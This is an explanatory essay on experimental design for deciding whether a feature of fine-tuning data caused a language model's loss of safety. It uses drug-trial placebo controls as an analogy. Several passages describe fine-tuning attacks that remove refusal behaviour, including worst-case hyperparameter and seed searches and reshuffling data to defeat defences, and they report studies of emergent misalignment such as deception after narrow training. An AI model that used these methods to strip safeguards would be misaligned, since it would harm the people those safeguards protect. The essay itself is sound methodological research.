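# Control conditions for attributing safety loss to fine-tuning

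## What it means to say that fine-tuning caused a safety loss

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that already works. For example, a company might train a general-purpose chat model on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of a task to make it better at that task. Developers of chat models give them safety training before release so that they refuse harmful requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud. Since 2023, researchers have reported many times that fine-tuning undoes part of this safety training, sometimes even when the examples contain nothing harmful. Many of these reports also attribute the loss to a particular feature of the training data, such as insecure code, an obedient persona or frequent use of bullet points.

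Fine-tuning changes many things in a model at once, and any of these changes could explain a loss of safety. To find out whether a particular feature of the training caused the loss, researchers need comparison models that went through the same training without that feature.

### How fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, each example pairs a prompt x with an answer y that the model should learn to give. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the supplied answers become more probable. Formally, it looks for weights θ that make this quantity small:

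L(θ) = − average of log p(y | x; θ) over the training examples

Here p(y | x; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to prompt x. The formula has no term for safety, so the model keeps or loses its refusals as a by-product of fitting the answers.

At each step of fine-tuning, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the direction in which to move the weights to make the answers in those examples more probable (the gradient), and moves them a short way. The learning rate sets how far the weights move, and the batch size sets how many examples go into each step. Larger batches mean fewer but steadier updates, as OpenAI explains in the documentation of its fine-tuning service. An epoch is one full pass through the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open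 models on sets of 14,624 question-and-answer pairs for five epochs, with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00002, which is roughly 1,140 steps per run.

They also used low-rank adapters, or LoRA, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* to reduce the memory and compute that fine-tuning needs. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a d × k weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is a d × r matrix, A is an r × k matrix, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, the frozen matrix has about 16.8 million entries and the adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original until the first training step.

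Chance can enter a run through those random values and through the order of the examples. A random-number generator produces both, and the training seed is the number that starts it. According to Microsoft's documentation page *Create a fine-tuning job*, the same seed and settings should reproduce the same model, with rare exceptions. A different seed gives a somewhat different model from the same recipe, which is why Fraser and colleagues ran each of their recipes five times. The experimenter chooses the learning rate, number of steps, batch size and adapter size. Together these make up the dose, which is how hard the training pushes the model away from where it began.

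### How researchers score safety

The usual test is a list of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. The model answers each one, and a judge (another language model, a trained classifier or a simple keyword rule) labels the answer safe or unsafe. The harmful-answer rate of a model M is then

R(M) = number of answers labelled harmful ÷ number of test requests

The attack success rate, also called the harmfulness rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model helps with. Fraser and colleagues used 440 requests in 44 categories, from hate speech to unqualified medical advice, and counted an answer as harmful if it gave substantial help with the request. Other tests grade each answer on a scale. StrongREJECT, for example, assigns a score between 0 and 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer is, so a vague yes scores lower than usable instructions.

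Refusal is the wrong measure when the prompts are harmless, because there is nothing to refuse. Research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow task misbehaves on unrelated prompts, uses an alignment score instead. A judge rates each answer from 0 (harmful or unethical) to 100 (helpful and safe) and separately rates its coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) follows earlier work in counting an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence condition keeps gibberish out of the count. Practice varies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) classifies refusals separately and, instead of taking a single score from the judge, averages all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probability. Once a threshold is applied, the result is a share of answers,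 as it is for refusal, so everything below about rates applies to it.

Much of the evidence comes from attack studies, in which researchers fine-tune a safety-trained model on data chosen to weaken its safeguards and report the harmful-answer rate before and after. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for such attacks, distinguishes malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer fine-tunes for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens the safeguards. It also requires that the attacked model lose no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, an attack can produce a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to give a criminal much help.

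### Three claims in one sentence

"Fine-tuning on this data breaks safety" is a typical finding, and it can mean any of the following.

- The possibility claim: some fine-tuning run can make this model less safe.
- The training-as-such claim: fine-tuning lowers safety more or less whatever the data.
- The content claim: a named feature of the training data, and not training as such, caused the loss.

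These claims matter for different decisions. A developer about to publish a model's weights needs to know what safety loss is possible. A firm that wants to fine-tune a model on its own customer-service logs should worry about the effect of training itself. Anyone who proposes to filter training data relies on the claim that the content of the data caused the loss. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) gives the reasoning: "if we can find the examples responsible, we can remove them before training." If the loss would have happened without those examples, filtering discards good data and doesn't prevent the loss.

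Parts of this division already appear in the literature. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) separates average-case safety (will an ordinary user remove the safeguards by accident?) from worst-case security (can any adversary remove them?). This is close to the distinction between training as such and possibility. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, argues that evidence of what a model does cannot by itself support a claim about why it does it. The paper holds that a causal claim needs interventions and tests of rival explanations, and it calls the absence of such control experiments a recurring failure.

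The training-as-such claim is probably false if taken literally. If any change to the weights damaged safety, random changes would too. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) models random updates and predicts that they should rarely reduce safety, whereas in published fine-tuning results the loss is common, fast and strongly dependent on the task. Fraser and colleagues tested whether the content or the process of fine-tuning was to blame. When they trained a small Llama model on answers it had written itself, its harmful-answer rate ended up far lower than after training on harmless answers written by people. This result comes from one model with a billion weights, so it does not settle the question. The version of the claim worth taking seriously seems to be that fine-tuning on ordinary data the model did not write often lowers safety, even though nobody put anything harmful in the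 data. This weaker claim is still enough to challenge content claims.

### Two contrasts

Call the safety-trained model before fine-tuning the starting model, and the model fine-tuned on the suspect data the treated model. A control arm is a model fine-tuned in the same way except for the feature under suspicion. Then

total change = R(treated) − R(starting model)

content effect = R(treated) − R(control arm)

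In a hypothetical example, a model gives harmful answers to 5% of test requests before fine-tuning and 40% after fine-tuning on the suspect data. A control arm, trained on the same prompts with the same settings but with harmless answers, reaches 28%. The total change is 35 percentage points. Of these, 23 also appear in the control arm, without the suspect content, and the remaining 12 are the content effect.

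An attack study that reports only the 5% and the 40% proves the possibility claim, because a model was fine-tuned and came out less safe. It doesn't establish the content claim, because those two numbers are compatible with any result in the missing control arm. The content would account for all 35 points if the control arm had stayed at 5%, and for none of them if it had reached 40%. If the control arm had reached 50%, the suspect answers would have done less damage than harmless ones. The two numbers also don't establish the training-as-such claim, which is about what other data would have done.

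Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, kept the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) the same before and after fine-tuning, to ensure that the differences they saw were "indeed induced by fine-tuning". This is the right precaution for measuring the total change, but it does not show which aspect of the fine-tuning caused that change.

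The two contrasts can give very different results in real experiments. One popular explanation of safety loss is gradient conflict, meaning that certain harmless-looking examples push the weights in directions that work against safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by fine-tuning on high-conflict examples, low-conflict examples and a random selection. All three broke safety to a comparable degree. In their experiments, harmless fine-tuning on only 100 examples could raise the rate of harmful answers from nearly 0% to as much as 85.7%, yet the difference between high-conflict and other data was close to zero. They conclude that conflict is a sufficient cause of the collapse but not a necessary one. Even "sufficient" seems too strong, because safety also collapsed without much conflict, so the experiment gives no sign that conflict contributed anything.

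The before-and-after change can also understate the effect of a particular intervention. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) examines safety defences that reduce one risk while raising another, and compares them with a control: plain fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, with a matched amount of updating. In one case, the unwanted risk rose by 35.7% after the defence and by 10.1% in the control, so some of the rise seems to come from fine-tuning in general. In another, it rose by 35.2% after the defence but fell by 5.8% in the control, so the total change understates the effect specific to the defence.

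A content effect is relative to its control arm. The 12-point gap in the example compares a model trained on harmful answers with one trained on harmless answers to the same prompts. If the control were instead a model trained on its own answers, the gap might well be wider, and it would also include any effect of training on text the model didn't write. A paper that reports "the effect of the data" without naming the control arm therefore hasn't fully specified the effect.

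### What an attacker's freedom proves

An attacker who holds a model's weights can choose the training data, the objective, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026, *A Few Steps Further*). The attacker also acts after the defender has committed to a model and released it.

The possibility claim is easy to prove because it requires only one choice of data and settings for which R(treated) exceeds R(starting model). Researchers studying attacks can therefore search as hard as they like and report the worst case they find, however many attempts failed. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack and kept the most harmful result that stayed within their limit on lost ability. Each of their 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one attack.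 A success that depends on the random seed also counts, because a real attacker can reshuffle the training data too. Qi and colleagues found that just shuffling the data under different seeds could defeat a defence that had held up in its original evaluation.

For some purposes, it isn't necessary to know which part of fine-tuning caused a safety loss. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as they could make it. They wanted to estimate the worst case, and which part of the training produced it hardly matters to a decision about release.

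Searching for the most damaging training settings does not support the content claim, and can weaken the case for it. Learning rate and number of steps affect the harmful-answer rate by themselves. Suppose the 40% in the example is the worst of 40 trials, while the 28% comes from a single run at default settings. The 12-point difference then reflects both the content of the data and the 39 extra attempts, and an equally thorough search on the harmless answers might have closed the gap. Searching equally hard in both arms removes that advantage, but it changes the question to how much damage each dataset can do at its worst settings. *TamperBench* put the harmless datasets through the same search as the harmful ones. On one Llama model with 8 billion weights, the attacks with harmless data averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT and the malicious attacks averaged 0.85. The 0.35 is an average of worst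 cases, so a developer who fine-tunes once on harmless data at sensible settings should usually expect less damage. The harmful and harmless datasets differ in prompts, style and harmfulness, so the gap of 0.50 cannot be attributed to any one of these.

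## How placebo controls work and how far the comparison with medicine holds

A patient who gets better after taking a pill may have recovered because of the drug, the natural course of the illness, or the attention and hope that come with treatment. To isolate the drug's effect, doctors give some patients the drug and others an imitation of it, a placebo, and credit the drug only with the difference in outcomes. The control arm in a fine-tuning study serves much the same purpose. The comparison is useful, but it depends on what a placebo is, which philosophers of medicine have found hard to define.

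### Characteristic and incidental features

The everyday definition of a placebo as an inert substance fails because, as Holman (2015) points out, water, salt and sugar are effective treatments for dehydration, low blood sodium and low blood sugar. Defining a placebo as a treatment that works through the mind also fails, because it would make all psychotherapy a placebo by definition.

In the 1980s the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum proposed a scheme that avoids both problems. Every treatment has characteristic features, which produce the benefit according to some theory of the treatment, and incidental features, which are all the others. *Psychotherapy and Placebos* gives the example of amoxicillin, whose characteristic feature is the antibiotic compound and whose incidental features include the pill's colour, bulking agent and price. A placebo for a disorder is a treatment whose characteristic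 features do not help with that disorder. A placebo effect is an effect of the incidental features, so real drugs have placebo effects too.

On this account, a treatment is a placebo only for a given disorder and according to a given theory. For example, someone who believes that acupuncture needles relieve pain only at the traditional points will accept needles placed elsewhere as a placebo. Someone who thinks needling anywhere helps will want a sham needle that doesn't pierce the skin. Someone who thinks pressure on the skin is enough will reject the sham needle as well.

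Grünbaum put no limits on what a theory may call characteristic, so a bad enough theory could list an antibiotic as incidental and thereby classify it as a placebo. A modified version of the scheme prevents this by counting a feature as characteristic only if it adds some benefit over a legitimate placebo control in a well-run trial and is not simply the patient's expectation that the treatment works. It also sets a stricter requirement for the control, which must reproduce all the effects of the treatment except the remedial effects of its characteristic features. The definition looks circular, because a legitimate control is itself defined as one without characteristic features, but in practice researchers start from a provisional classification and revise it when trial results contradict it.

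*Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* argues that it now makes little sense to call the causes of the placebo response "incidental", because researchers have identified much of what produces it, such as patients' expectations and learning history. That seems right, and it is a reason to use "incidental" to mean only "not the cause that this hypothesis names". In fine-tuning, the length of the answers may be incidental under one hypothesis and the suspected cause under another.

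### What each kind of control rules out

A no-treatment arm shows what would have happened anyway. Henry Beecher's 1955 paper on the power of placebos had no such arm and attributed all the improvement in placebo groups to the placebo. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2004) note that most later investigators had not compared placebo patients with untreated ones either. They reviewed trials that did and found no large effects overall. They found a possible small effect on patient-reported outcomes, especially pain, but could not clearly distinguish it from bias. The *European Headache Federation recommendations for placebo and nocebo terminology* therefore separate the placebo response, which is any change after taking a placebo, from the placebo effect, which is only the part due to the placebo's own mechanisms.

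A placebo arm matches the treatment arm on incidental features, which are the pill, the clinic visits, the attention and, if nobody knows who is getting what, the expectations. Side effects can reveal who is getting the drug. Older antidepressants cause a dry mouth, so patients who notice one may correctly guess that their pill is real and feel more hopeful. An active placebo contains an ingredient that imitates the side effect. Antidepressants show a smaller advantage in trials with active placebos than in trials with ordinary ones, which suggests that guessing had inflated the apparent benefit.

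Active placebos can also hide a drug's side effects. In trials of the flu drug oseltamivir, the placebo contained dehydrocholic acid, presumably to match the drug's bitter taste. Both the acid and the drug can upset the stomach, so the trials probably understated this side effect.

A negative control checks for bias with a comparison in which the suspected cause cannot be at work but the suspected bias can. If vaccinated people broke fewer bones than unvaccinated people, for example, the vaccine would not be the reason, and one would suspect that careful people are more likely to get vaccinated. Lipsitch and colleagues set out the conditions for such checks in epidemiology in 2010. The guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* builds on their framework and advises researchers to state the source and expected direction of the bias in advance. Finding no difference is only mildly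 reassuring because, the paper warns, two opposite biases can cancel out. It also warns that a difference may come from a measurement error that does not affect the main comparison.

### Two cases of placebos that may not have been inert

Golomb, Erickson and colleagues (2010), in *What's in placebos*, point out that no regulations govern what goes into a placebo. According to Global Family Doctor's *Placebo composition uncertain*, they found that published trials disclosed the ingredients 8.2% of the time for pills and 26.7% of the time for injections and other treatments. The ingredients can matter a good deal. Some trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs used olive oil as the placebo before researchers knew that it lowers cholesterol, which would have made the drugs look less effective. In a trial of an appetite drug for cancer patients, the placebo was lactose, which many such patients tolerate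 badly. The drug unexpectedly seemed to reduce stomach and bowel symptoms, perhaps because the placebo was causing them.

The dispute over REDUCE-IT, a trial of the purified fish-oil drug icosapent ethyl, is about the second kind of error. The trial randomised 8,179 patients at high risk of heart disease and followed them for a median of 4.9 years. *Identification and management of patients at high-risk for cardiovascular disease* reports that 17.2% of the drug group had a heart attack, stroke or other major event, compared with 22.0% of the placebo group. The hazard ratio was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.83), which means the drug group's risk at any given time was about 25% lower.

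The placebo was mineral oil, and the patients who took it got worse on several blood tests. Their median LDL ("bad") cholesterol rose by 10.2% in the first year, according to Health Canada's *Regulatory Decision Summary for Vascepa*. Ridker, Rifai and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Randomized Treatment With Icosapent Ethyl and a Mineral Oil Comparator*, later examined other markers of heart disease. MDedge's *New biomarker data add concerns over REDUCE-IT trial* lists median rises at 12 months of 21.9% in C-reactive protein and 28.9% in interleukin-1β, both signs of inflammation. Both barely changed in the drug group. Critics suspected that mineral oil was interfering with the absorption of statins, the cholesterol drugs these patients were also taking. If so, harm from the placebo accounted for part of the gap between the groups.

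Comparing REDUCE-IT with another trial, STRENGTH, cannot show whether the drug or the placebo explains their different results, because the trials differed in both. STRENGTH used corn oil as its placebo and found no benefit from omega-3 treatment. It tested a mixture of two omega-3 fatty acids, whereas REDUCE-IT used only one (*An Update on Omega-3 Polyunsaturated Fatty Acids and Cardiovascular Health* describes both).

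Defenders of REDUCE-IT reply that the changes were too small to matter much. *Do patients benefit from omega-3 fatty acids?* notes that C-reactive protein in the placebo group rose from 2.1 to 2.8 mg/L, still below the 4.3 mg/L at which patients in another well-known heart trial had started. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not confirm the statin hypothesis in its tests, BioPharma Dive reported, and its reviewers thought the rise in LDL was unlikely to invalidate the main result. The agency's advisory panel voted 16–0 that the evidence supported approval (BioWorld's *Amarin gets adcom vote in favor of Vascepa to reduce CV events*).

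The estimated effect of mineral oil mostly supports the defenders. *Eicosapentaenoic Acid* cites an estimate that mineral oil raised cardiovascular risk by about 3%. If that is right, the hazard ratio against an inert placebo would be about 0.75 × 1.03 = 0.77, a 23% reduction instead of the 25% the trial reported. Mineral oil would have had to raise risk by a third (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33) to account for the whole benefit. So the drug probably works, but the size of the benefit is less certain than the confidence interval suggests, because the interval allows only for chance. Ridker and colleagues called the implications for the 25% figure uncertain.

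Amarin, the drug's manufacturer, says REDUCE-IT's monitoring committee could not determine whether mineral oil or something else had caused the rise in LDL. An untreated arm would have helped to settle the question, but the trial did not have one.

### Translating the terms

| In a drug trial | In a fine-tuning study |
|---|---|
| Disorder | Harmful answers on a stated test |
| Theory of the treatment | Hypothesis about which feature of the data does the damage |
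| Characteristic feature | The suspect content |
| Incidental features | The weight update itself, the chat template (the fixed markers around each turn), and the layout, length, style and unfamiliar wording of the answers |
| No-treatment arm | The starting model |
| Placebo arm | A control arm: the same training without the suspect content |
| Active placebo | A control arm that also reproduces a side effect of the suspect data, such as how far it moves the weights |

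The "treatment" here is a suspected poison, but the subtraction works the same way.

Models are easier to study than patients in two respects. Patients change over time even if nobody treats them, which is why Beecher's before-and-after comparison misled him. A model's weights don't change until someone trains them, so measuring the model before fine-tuning also gives the no-treatment result, apart from noise in sampling and judging. Almost every fine-tuning study therefore has a no-treatment arm, which REDUCE-IT lacked. Researchers can also copy a model exactly and train one copy on the suspect data and the other on the control data, whereas no trial can give one patient both the drug and the placebo at the same time.

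The placebo arm is harder to translate to fine-tuning because no single control reproduces every incidental feature. Training a model on its own answers still updates the weights and uses the same chat template, but it removes the unfamiliar wording. Training it on harmless answers to the suspect prompts preserves the prompts, but the answers may differ in length or tone from the originals. Researchers who report using a placebo should specify which incidental features they held fixed, much as Golomb and colleagues want trial reports to list what is in the pill.

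Two machine-learning papers from 2026 use designs of this kind. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, tested whether small code-writing models get better at repairing failed programs after training on records of their errors. The placebo was an adapter trained on the same kind of records but with the errors assigned to the wrong tasks, which kept the form and made the content useless. İşcan required the real adapter to beat first the untrained model and then the placebo adapter. It beat neither, since the real adapter and the untrained model each passed the visible tests on 8 problems and the placebo adapter passed them on 10. İşcan notes that this does not prove the three equivalent.

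İşcan's two hurdles correspond to the total change and the content effect. In safety research, requiring a result to clear the first hurdle would sometimes be a mistake, since the total change can hide damage done by the content.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) used a yoked control, a design from animal research that at least two earlier machine-learning studies had also adopted. In the classic experiment, one dog of each pair could end electric shocks by pressing a panel. The other, yoked dog received the same number and duration of shocks whatever it did. Most of the yoked dogs later failed to learn to escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. The psychologist Russell Church objected that the two dogs are different individuals, and that the timing of the shocks always fits the first dog's behaviour better than the second's. Adding more pairs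 does not remove this bias.

Schulz avoided the problem by using eight pairs of copies of one small language model. In each pair, one copy earned rewards for giving a particular sequence of answers, and its yoked twin received the same rewards regardless of its answers. Both then trained on a new task, and the copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster in all eight pairs. From these two arms alone, Schulz could not have known whether having control had helped or lacking it had done harm. The same question arises about mineral oil. A third group of copies, which had no reward training, learned about as fast as the yoked copies, so most of the difference was a benefit of control.

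Yoking matched the rewards but not what the models practised. The copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, and their twins gave it in 634. Schulz ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on identical answers written in advance, and the advantage remained. An equivalent safety study would give the control arm the same prompts as the treated arm, in the same order and with the same number of updates, and change only the answers.

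### Where the analogy is weakest

The comparison with medicine is limited because models have no expectations. A sugar pill relieves pain, if it does, largely because the patient expects relief, whereas nothing in the training procedure depends on a model expecting a result. It would therefore be misleading to say that a fine-tuned model showed a placebo effect in this sense. But placebo controls also account for other incidental features of a treatment. A careful trial on unconscious patients, who expect nothing, would still give the control group an injection of the same fluid without the drug, because the needle or the fluid might do something. The weight update in fine-tuning is comparable to the needle, since it might have an effect whatever the model is trained on.

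People's expectations can also still affect the results. A researcher who knows which model was trained on the suspect data may search that model harder for failures. A judge may recognise the treated model by its style, as a doctor might recognise patients on an antidepressant by their dry mouths. Hiding the labels helps with the first problem but not the second. A negative control is a better check on the effect of style. Researchers can rewrite answers known to be safe so that they match the treated model's style, then count how many the judge calls harmful. All of those verdicts are errors, since the suspect content played no part in them.

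A second difficulty is that no dataset is inert. Any examples that change the weights may themselves affect safety, and Fraser and colleagues got very different harmful-answer rates from two kinds of harmless data. Medicine has the same problem, since olive oil and perhaps mineral oil have had effects when used as placebos, but researchers still use placebos. The content effect is therefore a comparison between two active datasets. If it is read as a comparison with nothing, the direction of the error depends on how the control data affects safety.

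In the earlier example, the harmful-answer rate was 28% in the control arm and 40% in the treated model, which put the content effect at 12 points. If 8 of the control arm's 28 points came from something peculiar to its harmless answers, such as an unusually eager tone that the suspect answers lack, a better control would have reached 20%, and the content effect would be 20 points. If the harmless answers instead included some refusals that kept the model safer, a better control would have ended above 28%, and the content effect would be smaller than 12 points. The natural way to check for either problem is to use a second control dataset with different peculiarities.

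Results in the control arm also vary from one setting to the next. *The Elastic Ruler* describes this problem in drug trials, where placebo responses differ between populations and seem to be growing over time. Similarly, a 12-point content effect in one model may not be the same finding as a 12-point effect in another, so papers should report the rate in each arm as well as the difference.

I think the most serious objection in a drug trial is that effects may not be additive, and this applies equally to fine-tuning experiments.

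Subtracting the control arm's rate from the treated model's assumes that the shared part of the training has the same effect in both arms, which may not be true. Training on harmful answers might do little damage to a model whose refusals are intact, but a great deal once the weight updates have weakened them. The difference is also limited because rates can't exceed 100%. The highest rate that Guo and colleagues saw after harmless fine-tuning was 85.7%, and even the worst content could add no more than 14.3 points to that.

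Despite this objection, if the arms differ only in content, we can still conclude that replacing the harmless answers with the suspect ones caused a 12-point increase in the rate under those settings. That is about a third of the total change of 35 points, but because of the objection, we can't conclude that the content was responsible for a third of the damage, or that removing it from a different training run would prevent a third of the loss.

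## Benign fine-tuning as a control, and what has to be matched

Control arms range from those that share little more than the training software with the treated model to those that share almost everything except the suspect content. Researchers have used four kinds of harmless data as controls, which the table lists from least to most closely matched.

| Control data | What it newly holds constant | Explanation it rules out if the treated model still loses more safety |
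|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | The training procedure | The mechanics of fine-tuning did all the damage |
| A general harmless corpus | Text that the model did not write | Any unfamiliar text would have done as much |
| Correct answers in the same domain | The subject matter | Training on this subject did it |
| Harmless answers to the same prompts | The prompts themselves | The prompts did it |

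If the treated model is still less safe than the control in the last row, the difference is due to the answers. It could come from their harmfulness, their form, or how improbable they were for the model before training.

### The model's own answers

In the own-answer experiment mentioned earlier, Fraser and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B to generate new answers to the questions in two public instruction sets, Dolly and Alpaca. They then fine-tuned the model on those answers, with the same compressed weights, adapter, settings and number of seeds as in their other runs.

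Training the model on its own answers did far less damage than training it on the answers that came with the datasets. Four epochs on Dolly's original answers raised the harmful-answer rate to between 73% and 82%, depending on the seed. After one epoch on its own answers to the Dolly prompts, the model was safer than at the start, and with more training it became slightly less safe than at the start. So the fine-tuning procedure alone explains little of the safety loss in this experiment.

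There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If the model itself produced the answers by ordinary random sampling, the average push on the weights at the start of training is

Σ p(y | x; θ) ∇ log p(y | x; θ) = ∇ Σ p(y | x; θ) = ∇ 1 = 0

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the pushes cancel. In a real run they don't cancel exactly, because the dataset is a finite sample and the model begins to memorise it over several epochs. Still, the push is much weaker than the one from somebody else's answers.

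This means that an own-answer control can clear the adapter, the compression and the chat template of blame, but it can't show that a large change to the weights would be harmless, because it probably makes only a small one. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from the "newness" of the content. That word covers unfamiliar facts, unfamiliar style and a stronger push on the weights, and their experiment doesn't separate these. (They also call both original sets of answers human-written, although an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's.)

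The starting model is also in doubt. The paper describes it as instruction-tuned but links to Meta's version without instruction tuning. If Fraser and colleagues used that version, part of the rise after training on other people's answers may come from the model learning to answer requests at all, which it could hardly have learned from its own answers.

### Unrelated data and correct answers in the same domain

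Fine-tuning on a general corpus is a useful control because some explanations of safety loss don't depend on what the fine-tuning data contains. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) lists two: safety training may be brittle, or the original model may resist alignment. If either fully explains the loss, fine-tuning on short stories should reduce safety about as much as fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

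Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, tried both kinds of control and called them placebos. Their main experiment measured how often a Qwen model with half a billion weights told the user to seek urgent care when given 93 prompts describing medical emergencies. The starting model did so for 29.0% of the prompts, compared with 10.8% after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice and 36.6% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice with the same adapter settings.

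The treated model's fall of 18.3 points was statistically significant, but the placebo model's rise of 7.5 points was not. The paper goes too far in describing the placebo as "ruling out generic drift". The 95% confidence interval for the placebo's change runs from −4.3 to +18.3 points, so the data are compatible with no change and with a rise as large as the treated model's fall. Ciaperoni and colleagues set 10 points as the threshold for a shift that matters, and much of the interval lies above it.

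The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 5.8 points, so a standard two-sided test would detect a true 10-point shift only about 40% of the time. Showing that correct advice had no important effect would require the whole interval to fall between −10 and +10. If the true effect is zero, that would usually take three or four times as many prompts.

The interval does make it unlikely that training on correct medical advice lowered the urgent-care rate by more than about 4 points, so training on medical text as such can't explain most of an 18-point fall. The best evidence for the content claim is the direct comparison of the two fine-tuned models, where Ciaperoni and colleagues report a difference of 25.8 points, with an interval from 14.0 to 37.6. A significant change in one arm and a non-significant change in the other wouldn't have been enough, since two such changes can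 be nearly the same size.

The content effect here is larger than the total change. Correct medical advice presumably includes telling people with chest pain to call an ambulance, so the placebo may have trained the behaviour the test measures.

Ciaperoni and colleagues used unrelated creative writing as the control in a second experiment, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The urgent-care rate was 46.2% before fine-tuning, 48.4% after fine-tuning on creative writing and 2.2% after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice. This is strong evidence that creative writing doesn't lower the rate the way harmful medical advice does.

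They also tested whether the models responded to a hint of danger by adding the words "but it's probably something serious" to each prompt. This significantly raised the starting model's rate but not the rates of the other two. From this they infer that the treated model's insensitivity to the hint was not specific to the medical training. The control was useful here, because comparing the treated model with the starting model alone could not have revealed that possibility. But the inference again treats a non-significant effect as no effect. The effect of the hint on the placebo model had an interval from −4.3 to 12.9 points, which overlaps most of the starting model's interval of 2.2 to 17.2. It's quite possible that the creative-writing training left the model's sensitivity intact.

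### Harmless answers to the same prompts

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses matched benign controls on a large scale. It introduces EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment, and applies it to eight open models and 13 datasets, including wrong financial advice, false mathematics and flattering answers. For 12 of the datasets, the control has the same prompts with good answers.

EMERGE covers eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and help with dangerous requests, with 3,202 test items in total. It leaves out test items on the subject of the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice that gives more bad medical advice has only learned its task. For each behaviour, the score is

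shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, 1 means the worst possible rate, and a negative number means an improvement. For example, a model whose deception rate rises from 60% to 77% has a shift of about 0.43, because the rate rose by 17 points out of a possible 40.

On average, the suspect datasets produced a shift of 0.233 and the controls a shift of −0.023. Under these settings, training on the same prompts with good answers did almost no harm. The exception was Ministral, a 14-billion-parameter model, which reached 0.275 after training on secure code. No other control exceeded 0.090, and secure code was the only control that did not reuse the prompts of its suspect dataset. One case can't prove that the mismatch caused Ministral's shift, but results like this make loosely matched controls hard to interpret.

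For deception, the shift in each arm matters as well as the difference between them. The suspect data produced a shift of 0.429 and the controls one of −0.114, so the content effect is 0.543. About a fifth of that is improvement in the control arm. Compared with leaving the model alone, the damage from the suspect data is 0.429.

The controls also help to separate lost safety from lost ability. A model may fail a test of hallucination because it has forgotten facts. On average, the models trained on suspect data lost 1.36 percentage points on tests of ability, while the controls gained 0.14. Across all the runs, changes in ability correlated only weakly with the behaviours that EMERGE scores against a correct answer, so this 1.5-point difference is probably too small to explain the gap in behaviour. But Ministral, which had the largest average shift of any model (0.565), lost 6.67 points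 of ability, so its score is less certain.

These near-zero results in the controls don't necessarily contradict the reports that harmless fine-tuning weakens safety. EMERGE trained for one epoch, at half the learning rate that Fraser and colleagues used for five. Its control answers were also aligned by design, unlike those in an ordinary instruction set. The result shows only that harmless fine-tuning doesn't always damage safety.

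A control that shows little change is informative only if the suspect data had an effect. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed under the suspect data (0.001), possibly because its unusual architecture left much of the network outside the adapter's reach. If it also barely changed under the control data, we can't infer from that whether harmless data is safe for it.

Matched benign controls suit research on emergent misalignment because most of the prompts are ordinary questions. They work less well for attack datasets made of harmful requests, since the harmless answer to a harmful request is usually a refusal, and training on refusals gives the control extra safety training. In the earlier example, the starting model gave harmful answers to 5% of requests and the treated model to 40%. If a control trained on refusals ends at 1% and one trained on harmless questions and answers ends at 28%, the content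 effect is 39 points measured against the first and 12 against the second. The first figure is larger because training on refusals hides the damage that ordinary training would have done. Own-answer controls have the same problem, because a safety-trained model's own answers to harmful requests are mostly refusals too. With such datasets it's better to run both controls and report both differences.

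### What to match

A matched control should share the following with the treated arm, as well as the learning rate.

- The prompts, in the same order.
- The number of examples and the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Fraser and colleagues gave Dolly and Alpaca exactly the same number of examples, yet fine-tuning an OpenAI model on Dolly cost them $37.95 and on Alpaca $17.42, because Dolly's examples contain more tokens.
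- The number of training steps. With a fixed batch size and number of epochs, a bigger dataset means more steps, as Fraser and colleagues warn. EMERGE fixes the number of tokens per batch at 16,384 instead. If 6,000 suspect examples average 200 tokens and their controls average 300, the suspect arm takes about 73 steps and the control arm about 110.
- The chat template and system prompt, in training and in testing. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found that the version of Llama 2 without safety training appeared safer when they used the chat template. It was repeating the system prompt, which their keyword rule mistook for a refusal.
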